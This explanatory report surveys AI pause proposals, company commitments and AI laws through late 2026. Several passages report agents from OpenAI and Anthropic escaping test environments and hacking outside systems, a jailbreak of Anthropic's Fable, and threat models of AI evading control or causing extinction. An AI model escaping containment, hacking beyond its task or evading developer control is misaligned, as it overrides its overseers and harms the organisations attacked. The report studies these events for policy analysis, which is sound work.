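The open letter of March 2023 asked for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to last at least six months, with no end date set, and the leading companies didn't adopt it. That September, Davidmanheim called a six-month pause a distraction, though one that had shifted the public debate. Davidmanheim argued that nobody could monitor or enforce such a pause, and that companies might respond to a voluntary one by carrying on as before and releasing models slightly later. Davidmanheim preferred that countries immediately pass laws that would, from 2025, ban any system larger than GPT-4 that an international body had not reviewed.

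The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 was more modest, though its signatories had more inside knowledge. Over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted governments to be able to slow AI down, but left open when and by how much. They therefore requested neither a slowdown nor a pause, and someone who thinks AI is moving at the right speed today could sign the letter without contradiction.

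### Companies' promises to pause

A company can also make an if-then commitment, a promise to halt if a model reaches a certain capability and not to continue until certain safeguards are in place. Northmere might promise that if a model can break into a company's network unaided, it will suspend training until criminals can't steal the model's weights. Unlike the 2023 letter, this promise includes both a trigger and an exit condition. But Northmere runs the tests, decides whether the safeguards are good enough and can rewrite the policy.

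Companies do seem to have rewritten their pause commitments. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated commitments to pause development if their systems approached danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, relying mostly on public documents and partly on a survey that five companies completed. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns.

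Anthropic's public statements in 2026 fit the finding. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. This promise has no threshold, and Anthropic would judge when it applies. In June, according to Fortune (2026), the company supported a pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. On 10 November, it announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It postponed one training run but continued its research.

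For the other three companies, the finding rests on the reviewers' judgement. "Weakened or eliminated" also covers very different changes, from deleting a promise to adding an exception that lets the company match a reckless competitor. With that exception, the promise still applies when competitors behave well.

Companies still sometimes halt, even though their promises have weakened. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release among the setbacks that delayed OpenAI by weeks to months after its agents had escaped their test environments. But OpenAI halted because something had already gone wrong, and an if-then commitment is meant to bring about a halt before that happens. Amodei's November principles would turn such commitments into law. A company could then no longer relax the rule on its own, but officials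 would have to make the same difficult judgements about safety.

### What piles up during a pause

One objection to any halt is that progress continues out of sight and arrives all at once when the halt ends. Chip makers keep delivering chips, researchers keep having ideas, and companies can prepare training data for later. The AI Futures Project calls unused computing power "dry tinder" because it could fuel a very fast takeoff when an agreement ends. Chips that serve customers pose nearly the same risk, since a company can switch them back to training.

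A partial ban also shifts effort to work it doesn't restrict. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and to look for better training methods in the meantime. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without better pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later o3 model predicted unseen text about equally well after pretraining, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

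If effective compute kept growing 12.5-fold a year, as estimated earlier, throughout a one-year ban on training, the first run afterwards could use 12.5 times as much effective compute as the last one before it. Developers would catch up to where they would have been without the ban, but in one step, with no intermediate models to learn from.

This is a worst case, because researchers need large experiments to find some improvements, and investors have less reason to buy training chips that nobody is allowed to use for training. Safety research and better defences against theft also accumulate during a pause. Whether a pause leaves the world safer depends on whether these grow faster than the stock of improvements and chips. A ban that also halted safety experiments on new models would make a safer outcome less likely.

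A good exit rule can also prevent the leap. Suppose that after the year's pause, the largest permitted run doubles every three months. Developers would need about 11 months to reach the size that was possible on the day the pause ended. Effective compute growing 12.5-fold a year would meanwhile double about every 3.3 months, so the limit would take about ten years to catch up with it. Most of the accumulated compute would stay out of training for a long time, provided that someone still enforced the limit. If the pause ended because an agreement had collapsed, nobody would enforce it, and the objection would be strongest.

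### Will rivals catch up?

The other main objection is that a country halting alone gives up its lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is about 4 to 8 months behind the United States in raw capabilities and would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Amodei says the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

Catching up would take longer than the current lag because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms, and a halt would leave Chinese companies with nothing new to copy. If the lag has been steady, China now advances at about the American pace, so if it took a year to make four to eight months of progress, it would be moving at between a third and two-thirds of that pace. The AI Futures Project presents this slowdown as its own judgement. If Chinese companies could keep up their present speed without American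 help, they would catch up in four to eight months rather than a year.

The same arithmetic shows why a slowdown is easier to sustain than a halt. In the table, the United States starts with a six-month lead, and both countries' speeds are relative to today's.

| American speed | Chinese speed | How long the lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 6 months |
| 0% | 50% | 12 months |
| 50% | 100% | 12 months |
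| 50% | 75% | 24 months |
| 50% | 50% | Indefinitely |

China might choose to slow down too, because it also wants AI development to be safe. If it doesn't, the AI Futures Project would have American companies speed up again once Chinese dominance seemed imminent. That exit condition works only if American officials can tell how capable China's secret models are and companies can restart quickly.

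Parrack argues that the lead in computing power matters more than the lead in capabilities, and that the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China. A leading American company might have 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which could make its research about 1.9 times as fast if the two had equally capable AI. At that rate, an American company that had lost its entire lead could regain a six-month lead in about seven months. The United States could also run about nine times as many AI workers as China with equally good models.

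The advantage would shrink if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips in one project while American companies kept competing. Mowshowitz lists three bills to restrain China that Amodei supports, including one on chip security. So Amodei's answer to the China objection depends partly on laws that Congress has not yet passed.

A lead is also worth little if a rival can steal the models behind it. American companies can't yet protect their models' weights against a determined government, so if they race ahead, China might steal the most dangerous models soon after they're built. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down while rushing to improve security could leave the United States with a *larger* lead by the time AI surpasses humans. This is also the best argument for Anthropic's training delay, since the company mainly wanted the time for security and alignment.

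The same objection applies between companies. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, believes that Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control and then pause to work on alignment, but expects its lead at that point to be less than a month. A reply to StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance when a rival does, stopping alone makes things worse. If a halt by every company would raise the chance to 95%, Anthropic should stop alone only if its example had at least a 57% chance of bringing about that halt. But any company that trusts itself more than its rivals can make the same calculation, so they could all conclude that they should keep going.

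Lifland and Amodei differ mainly over how much time safety requires. Amodei hopes that a year or two of careful work is enough. If so, the United States might get much of that time from its existing lead, especially if it slows down instead of halting. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any plausible lead would last, and that the United States would therefore probably need an agreement with China.

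## How far had laws moved from procedures to limits by the end of 2026?

By early December 2026, no law in the United States, the European Union or China capped the computing power of a training run or set a maximum probability of catastrophe. Most laws on frontier models required disclosure, and one American state required independent audits. Yet in June, the American government took two of the most capable models off the market for almost three weeks without an AI statute, an audit or a published reason.

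### The federal government's first rules

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. This was the first working compute threshold, according to the law-review article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it hadn't finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The reporting requirement, the first federal procedure, had lasted less than 15 months and didn't lead to anything stricter.

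The government returned to the subject after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that in May Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a Commerce Department centre test their models before release. On 2 June Trump signed a new executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directed security agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".

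Under the order, a developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. TechTarget notes that an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence.

Developers could calculate for themselves whether a model exceeded Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Trump's 2026 order uses a capability threshold, which is a more direct measure of the danger, but the threshold is secret, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered. The test also concerns only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen might fall outside it.

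Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that agencies finished the details of the scheme in early August and kept them private. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump to publish them.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company switched off both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

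The government never published the directive or its reasons. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) said that officials seemed to have learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and that other public models could find them too. It argued that almost no developer could release a new model if officials applied the same standard to everyone. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and outsiders can't check it while the evidence is secret.

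The most likely legal basis for the directive was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. That law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but it had never used one to deny all foreigners access to a product.

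The US government lifted its export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in exchange to look for and fix security problems, tell officials when it saw malicious use, and help write standards for later models. The government got these procedural commitments by first imposing a hard limit. The directive looked to outsiders like a stop because it had no published end date or exit condition, but it lasted only 18 days and didn't prevent Anthropic from training new models.

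On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, explaining that the government had asked it to. The administration approved a general release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no company could treat such a request as voluntary after what had happened to Anthropic. The think tank is a persistent critic of Trump, but much of its evidence is OpenAI's own announcement. Still, two cases within a month don't amount to a licensing system, and because the August framework is secret, outsiders can't tell how many later releases waited for approval.

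The directive probably didn't contradict the executive order legally, though the think tank also calls it a stark contradiction. The sentence about licences limits only what that section of the order authorises, and the Commerce Department seems to have relied on a different law, so such a sentence gives a developer little protection.

### Bills, drafts and an accord

In June 2026, Amodei's proposals, including a legal power to block models, went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. A bipartisan House draft from the same month would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

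By 11 September, senators from both parties were discussing exactly such a power. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, describes a draft that would:

- give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care", so that they must design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks;
- let the government block the release of a model it considers unsafe, and let the company challenge the decision in federal court;
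- stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

The negotiators had published no text and disagreed about who should test the models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Senator Maria Cantwell wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test them. The talks had stalled by 29 September, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* doubts that the senators could even introduce a bill before the November elections.

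The same day, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent auditor checks it again, and a board committee receives all the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

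The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Still, it has had some effect as a first step, because in December the White House's AI task force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside auditors. No statute backs that demand, but it is the closest the federal government has come to the sequence that supporters of graduated regulation describe, in which a mild commitment becomes a demand.

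Anthropic wrote its own bill. Politico obtained the confidential draft in October, and TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) summarises it. Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each company and its frontier models. An evaluator who found a catastrophic risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department would then take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release.

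The judge could do so only if the model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control.

The two drafts differ over who has to go to court. Suppose evaluators find that Northmere's new model could help someone release a pathogen. Under the Senate draft, the government would block the model and Northmere would have to sue to lift the block. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge before it could block the model. Court cases take time, and in the meantime the model would stay blocked under the Senate draft but could be released under Anthropic's.

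Anthropic's draft would also bar any other part of the government from suspending a model's development, release or internal use, which would prevent a repeat of the government's action in June. The company can defend this on principle, because it asked at the time for a transparent blocking process based on technical facts, but it would also benefit from the ban more than anyone else.

Two details of the draft look weak given earlier evidence. The draft lets a developer pay its own evaluator as long as the evaluator remains independent, but in the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported much more truthfully once the plants they inspected no longer chose or paid them. TechSpot describes a threshold for the size of the harm but none for its probability, so a judge would have to decide how likely a disaster must be.

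The wording closely follows California's, which counts damage from a single incident. If the bill does the same, a model that helped thousands of criminals carry out small ransomware attacks could cause many billions of dollars of damage without reaching the threshold.

Other proposals go further. TechSpot reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence and sentence developers who break the ban to 20 years in prison. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October Cantwell published a separate framework for catastrophic risks and a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue developers. Congress had passed none of these by early December.

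### The states dropped their limits first

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which came close to a hard limit. It would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required a way to shut models down and, from 2026, a yearly independent audit. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from a technology industry association, summarises his objections as a concern that it was too broad and not properly based on risk. After the veto, state legislators turned from liability towards transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

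California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has applied since January 2026. A developer with a model trained using more than 10²⁶ FLOP and annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model. Developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require audits or let the state block a model.

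New York's RAISE Act changed in much the same direction, but faster. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December with amendments that removed this prohibition. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the amendments also brought the act closer to California's law. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. The act takes effect in January 2027 and doesn't require audits either.

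Illinois restored the audit requirement with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. An independent third party must now audit a developer's safety practices. Dunne (2026) notes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that no other American jurisdiction requires this.

Dunne thinks the three laws look more like an intentionally coordinated set than a series of steps in which Illinois went further than California. If so, Illinois didn't add audits because of what California had learned from disclosure. That was very unlikely anyway, because California's law had applied for only six months. Over a longer period, lawmakers in California and New York also moved from limits to procedures. Both states began with a prohibition and dropped it to get any law passed.

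This gives some support to the political argument for mild rules, but much less to the idea that mild rules lead to strict ones, because states have so far mostly copied the first step. Bills like SB 53 have also appeared in Michigan and Massachusetts, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks.

A federal law could also override state laws. The House draft would do so for three years, and the Senate draft would do so for certain risks. In September, a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked senators for mandatory independent audits and binding federal standards, with states free to add stricter rules. If Congress replaced the state laws with only voluntary testing, developers would have fewer duties than before.

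### Europe enacted both at once

The European Union comes closest to the proposed order. Lawmakers adopted the AI Act in June 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the Commission can evaluate a model itself, restrict its access to the European market and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Northmere's only income were the $800 million a year it earns from AI, its fine could reach $24 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

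The act doesn't require regular independent audits. Developers evaluate their own models, but the Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate a model if it suspects a problem. The act also sets no numerical limit on risk, so the Commission has to judge each case. A licensing official does the same, but under the act a developer may sell its model until the Commission objects.

European lawmakers put developers' duties and the power to restrict a model into one statute, rather than adding the power after the duties had been tested. The power took effect a year after the duties, which gave developers and officials time to prepare without requiring a second vote. A legislature that worries it may not be able to pass stricter powers later could copy this design.

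The Commission may soon use the powers for the first time. A Bloomberg story of 4 December, relayed by Reuters, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems.

A legal dispute is likely. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) mentions lawyers who think the act's research exemption covers such testing. The exemption applies to research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not to testing in real-world conditions. The agents reached real systems although nobody had intended them to, and the wording doesn't settle whether that counts as real-world testing. If the lawyers are right, the act has the same gap as any rule that applies only at release.

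### China's filing rules

China has required registration for longer than Europe or the American states. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service that can influence public opinion. By March 2025 the regulator had listed 346 services. Officials can test a service and refuse to list it, so registration works much like a licence to release.

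The Chinese rules also set a numerical limit on failures. Under a technical standard from 2024, a developer samples at least 1,000 of its model's answers to test questions, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The developer may do the assessment itself or hire someone else. The limit took effect years before Western researchers had agreed on how to set one, but it mainly concerns content such as subversion, discrimination and false information. A rule that tolerates 100 failures in 1,000 would be useless against a model that can help someone make a weapon.

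The filing rules have no compute threshold, and they don't cover a model that a company never offers to the public. A Chinese developer could therefore use a very capable model for its own AI research without filing. China's experience shows that a government can run registration on a large scale, but it is little evidence of whether registration leads to limits on catastrophic risk, because officials designed the system mostly for a different purpose.

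### Limits from voters and a lawsuit

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on local measures to restrict data centre construction. CNBC counted 41 in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, as Capital B reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

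These measures limit computing capacity without requiring registration, an audit or any finding about risk. They are a poor substitute for a compute cap because a company can build in the next county, and because they block data centres whatever their use, including one that would handle a hospital's records instead of training AI.

The effect on frontier training is probably small unless many more places follow. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI reports, a developer that lost a tenth of its planned capacity would reach a training run of any given size only about 24 days later. Losing half would delay it by about five months.

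Nine days after the vote, several nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

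Public Citizen, one of the nonprofits, had also signed the September letter asking the Senate for audits and binding standards. The letter described those safeguards as a minimum, so it is consistent with the lawsuit, but Public Citizen is pursuing the first and last steps of regulation at once. The lawsuit would also require a judge to decide whether an entire line of research should end, using laws that legislators wrote to deal with dishonest sellers.

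### What moved the rules

The table puts the main measures in order of date.

| Date | Place | Measure | Type | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | China | Assessment and filing before public launch | Procedure that works like a licence | In force |
| October 2023 | United States | Reports on training above 10²⁶ FLOP | Procedure | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
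| June 2024 | European Union | AI Act | Procedure, with a power to restrict models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| September 2024 | California | SB 1047 | Audits and a ban on unreasonably risky releases | Newsom vetoed it |
| September 2025 | California | SB 53 | Procedure, no mandatory audit | In force since January 2026 |
| December 2025 | New York | RAISE Act | Procedure, no mandatory audit | Takes effect in January 2027 |
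| 2 June 2026 | United States | Executive order on testing | Voluntary procedure | In force, with a secret framework |
| 12 June 2026 | United States | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Hard bound | Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June |
| July 2026 | Illinois | SB 315 | Procedure, with mandatory audits | Signed |
| September 2026 | United States | Senate draft | Duty of care and a power to block | Talks stalled, no published text |
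| 29 September 2026 | United States | White House Accord | Voluntary procedure, with audits | Six companies signed |
| October 2026 | United States | Anthropic's draft bill | Audits and court-ordered bans | Draft |
| 3 November 2026 | American towns and counties | Votes on data centres | Hard bound on construction | Industry lost nearly all of them |
| 12 November 2026 | San Francisco | Lawsuit against five developers | Stop | Filed |
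| December 2026 | European Union | Investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI | Enforcement | Planned |

Shocks explain the American changes of 2026 much better than filings do. The announcement of Mythos led to the June order, and a report of a jailbreak apparently led to the export controls. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) cites people with knowledge of the Senate talks who said the bill was largely a response to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher. Coxon had warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). The September letter to the Senate cites the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. Europe's planned investigations respond to the same incidents.

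California's disclosure law, SB 53, could hardly have had this effect yet. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a paper written for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the law is meant to generate evidence for later policies by trusting companies to design their own safeguards while the state checks their claims. But the state's first public summary of incident reports isn't due until 2027. Legislators elsewhere spent 2026 reacting to news stories and company announcements. Officials may have acted on what they learned from confidential reports, but outsiders would have no way of knowing.

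Procedures brought many of the incidents to light, so "incidents, not procedures" is too simple. Anthropic found all four of its break-ins by going through its own records, and it announced Mythos's hacking ability before any disaster had revealed it. The company made these checks voluntarily and could have kept quiet about the results, which supports the case for making such checks compulsory. But these cases don't show that a legislature will impose limits in response to a routine report that makes no headlines.

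Later proposals have also borrowed definitions from procedural laws. Anthropic's draft bill takes its thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people from California law, where they only define which risks a developer has to write about. In the draft, they would determine which models a judge may ban. A definition that does little harm in a disclosure law can create a serious loophole in a ban, so legislators who expect to tighten a law later have a reason to define its terms more carefully than the first version requires.

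### How much fourteen months can show

Only about 14 months separate the signing of SB 53 from December 2026. If mild laws led to hard limits after five years on average, with the same chance in every month, the probability of seeing no limit in the first 14 months would be about 79%. Someone who began with even odds between this theory and the theory that mild laws never lead to limits would now give the first one about a 44% chance. The lack of a hard limit is therefore almost no evidence against starting with procedures.

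In June the Commerce Department took two models offline with a single letter. This shows that a government can restrict a company before it has built a register and trained auditors, contrary to what some supporters of procedures argue. It was an easy case because one American company, Anthropic, ran both models on computers it controlled and chose to obey. The same letter would have achieved little against a model whose weights anyone could download, or against a secret training run. And because the department acted without procedures, outsiders can't tell whether the danger was real, whether Anthropic's later promises removed it, or whether a rival's model deserved the same treatment.

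It is also impossible to tell from the record which effects came from policy and which came from the people in charge. Within two years, the same president revoked the reporting rule, declared testing voluntary, imposed the export controls and then praised self-policing. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over military uses of its models, so some people suspected that it had singled the company out. Another government with the same laws might have done none of this. The European sequence depends less on one person, but the Commission's enforcement powers are only four months old, and it has not yet restricted a frontier model.

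## Should the hard limits come first?

The American states and the European Union began by requiring developers to disclose information and test their systems. Some critics instead want governments to halt or cap the most dangerous work now and write the detailed rules later. Researchers at MIRI expect superintelligence to kill everyone and doubt that any procedure could make it safe. The AI Futures Project argues that a crude halt is easier to run than a good system of audits.

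### What an auditor could certify

In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, set out MIRI's position. They see no reason for AI to stop improving once it reaches human level. They argue that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, and that a system that powerful with the wrong goals would be lethal. They therefore expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and they think only an aggressive policy response can prevent it.

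On this view, an audit might find faults in a superintelligence but could do little to show that it was safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* states that nobody, "including regulators or an international standards body", knows how to align advanced AI with human values. An auditor would therefore have no description of a safe superintelligence to compare the real one with.

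That argument concerns systems far more capable than today's, and auditors have found problems with current models and companies. Audits may be useful now and stop being enough later, and the dispute is over whether anyone would notice that change in time.

The MIRI researchers oppose waiting to impose hard limits because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Waiting also lets more chips spread and gives governments time to build secret data centres. A cap on training works only until someone trains a dangerous model. After that, officials have to control everyone who runs it, which takes much more intrusive monitoring.

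This last point is hard to answer, but the draft treaty, too, is partly out of date. It would let people keep using existing models, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests that some of those already speed up AI research. Inspectors would have to check what people used them for, which is the kind of control the researchers hoped to avoid.

MIRI's own plans begin with preparing for a halt. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, would first build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI on demand. They think even people who aren't worried about alignment should want that ability. The halt itself would follow once there was the political will.

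Barnett and Scher compare four possible futures. They rate light regulation of private companies, which is roughly today's situation, as high-risk for loss of control and misuse. They rate a race led by the American government as high-risk for loss of control and war, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects as high-risk for war. Only the fourth, the Off Switch and halt, gets a low rating for loss of control. The ratings are their own judgements, and they concede that a halt would be difficult to implement, would delay AI's benefits and isn't a complete strategy.

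An appendix to MIRI's draft agreement outlines six stages, which the researchers call a hypothetical path rather than a recommendation. The United States and China first make joint declarations and start tracking chips. They then exchange confidential disclosures every year and notify each other before major training runs. In the third stage they negotiate limits and test ways of checking them, but the limits take effect only in the fourth. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence.

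The path looks a lot like Amodei's, since it starts with disclosure and moves on to prohibition. The disagreement is more about what the early steps are for. If the goal is a halt, a register of chips is valuable because a halt requires one, while a law that only produces longer safety reports contributes very little.

### Driving in fog

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, objects to slowing AI development instead of stopping it. He imagines driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that the edge could be anywhere. He first compared Amodei's September proposals to slowing to 50 km/h, which still leaves the car heading for the canyon, and he thinks the driver has to stop. After Amodei's November essay, Häggström raised that figure to 85 km/h. The campaign group PauseAI similarly calls for a pause.

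Whether slowing down helps depends on how soon the fog lifts. Suppose the edge is 12 months away at full speed, though the driver doesn't know this. The fog has the same chance of lifting each month, and the driver stops safely as soon as it does. The table gives the chance that the car reaches the edge before the fog lifts.

| Average time until the fog lifts | At 90 km/h | At 85 km/h | At 50 km/h | Stopped |
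|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14% | 12% | 3% | 0% |
| 2 years | 61% | 59% | 41% | 0% |
| 20 years | 95% | 95% | 91% | 0% |

Slowing to 50 km/h removes most of the risk if researchers can understand the danger in about six months, but it hardly helps if they need 20 years. Slowing to 85 km/h achieves little in any row. MIRI's researchers expect that alignment may take decades, so they have good reason to prefer a stop. Someone who shares Amodei's hope for a year or two of careful work has a reason to slow down substantially.

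Comparing AI development to driving a car leaves out whatever people can learn only by building new models. It also leaves out that there is more than one developer, and that everyone is exposed to the risks all of them take.

Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. In an earlier essay, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025), a taxi driver offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising bridge, with a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Hardly anyone would agree. Advanced AI offers much more than five minutes, but the possible loss is also larger. The MIRI researchers cite a 2023 survey of people at top AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperforms humans at every task.

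### The simplest measure first

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals start with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, because a government could impose it sooner than other measures and enforce it with a simple rule, such as making companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. The group thinks the United States could make its companies slow down today with essentially no preparation.

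The pause is a stopgap until the government is ready to replace it with either minimum compute shares or the nine-month rule, and the group recommends choosing only one. The group's preferred rule, a risk limit, comes last because it takes the most preparation. If catastrophic capabilities still seem far enough away, the government might skip the pause and start with one of the two replacements.

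| Step | AI Futures Project | What officials must be able to do | Procedures first | What officials must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Temporary pause on improving frontier models | Tell whether a company is training at all | Registration, disclosure and incident reports | Collect and check documents |
| 2 | Minimum shares of compute for customers and published safety research, or a nine-month wait before a model may do AI research | Measure how a company uses its compute, or recognise AI research | Independent audits, then a power to block dangerous models | Find qualified auditors and judge their findings |
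| 3 | Maximum risk for each company | Estimate the chance of a catastrophe | Waiting periods, capability thresholds or caps | Measure capabilities or count operations |

The AI Futures Project's order starts with a pause, which is easy for officials, and ends with the rule that requires the most judgement. The procedures-first order starts with disclosure, which is easy for companies, and leaves the rules that restrict developers most until last.

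A total ban is also easier to check than a partial one. Suppose Northmere has 100,000 chips and used half of them to make its models more capable. A limit of 5% of its chips would let it use 5,000 for that work. If auditors mistake another 3,000 research chips for chips that serve customers, Northmere does 60% more capability research than the law allows. Under a pause, the same mistake would leave it with 6% of its former research, and an auditor who found any chip training a new model would have clear proof of a violation.

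Supporters of procedures can reply that even a simple pause needs a register. This objection is fairly weak within the United States, because officials already know the few companies involved, but it is much stronger between countries. The AI Futures Project thinks that if governments agreed on a pause without preparing for it, each might have to shut down the large majority of its AI chips to satisfy the others. With the right equipment, countries could keep those chips running for customers, so preparation may determine whether they can afford an international pause.

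### Will there be time for the later steps?

A gradual plan fails if the danger arrives before the plan is complete. The AI Futures Project wants aggressive limits in place by a point that the earliest of its median estimates puts in 2027. California's first public summary of incident reports is due the same year. If that estimate is right, lawmakers will only be getting the first results of the plan's first step when the aggressive limits, its last step, should already be in place.

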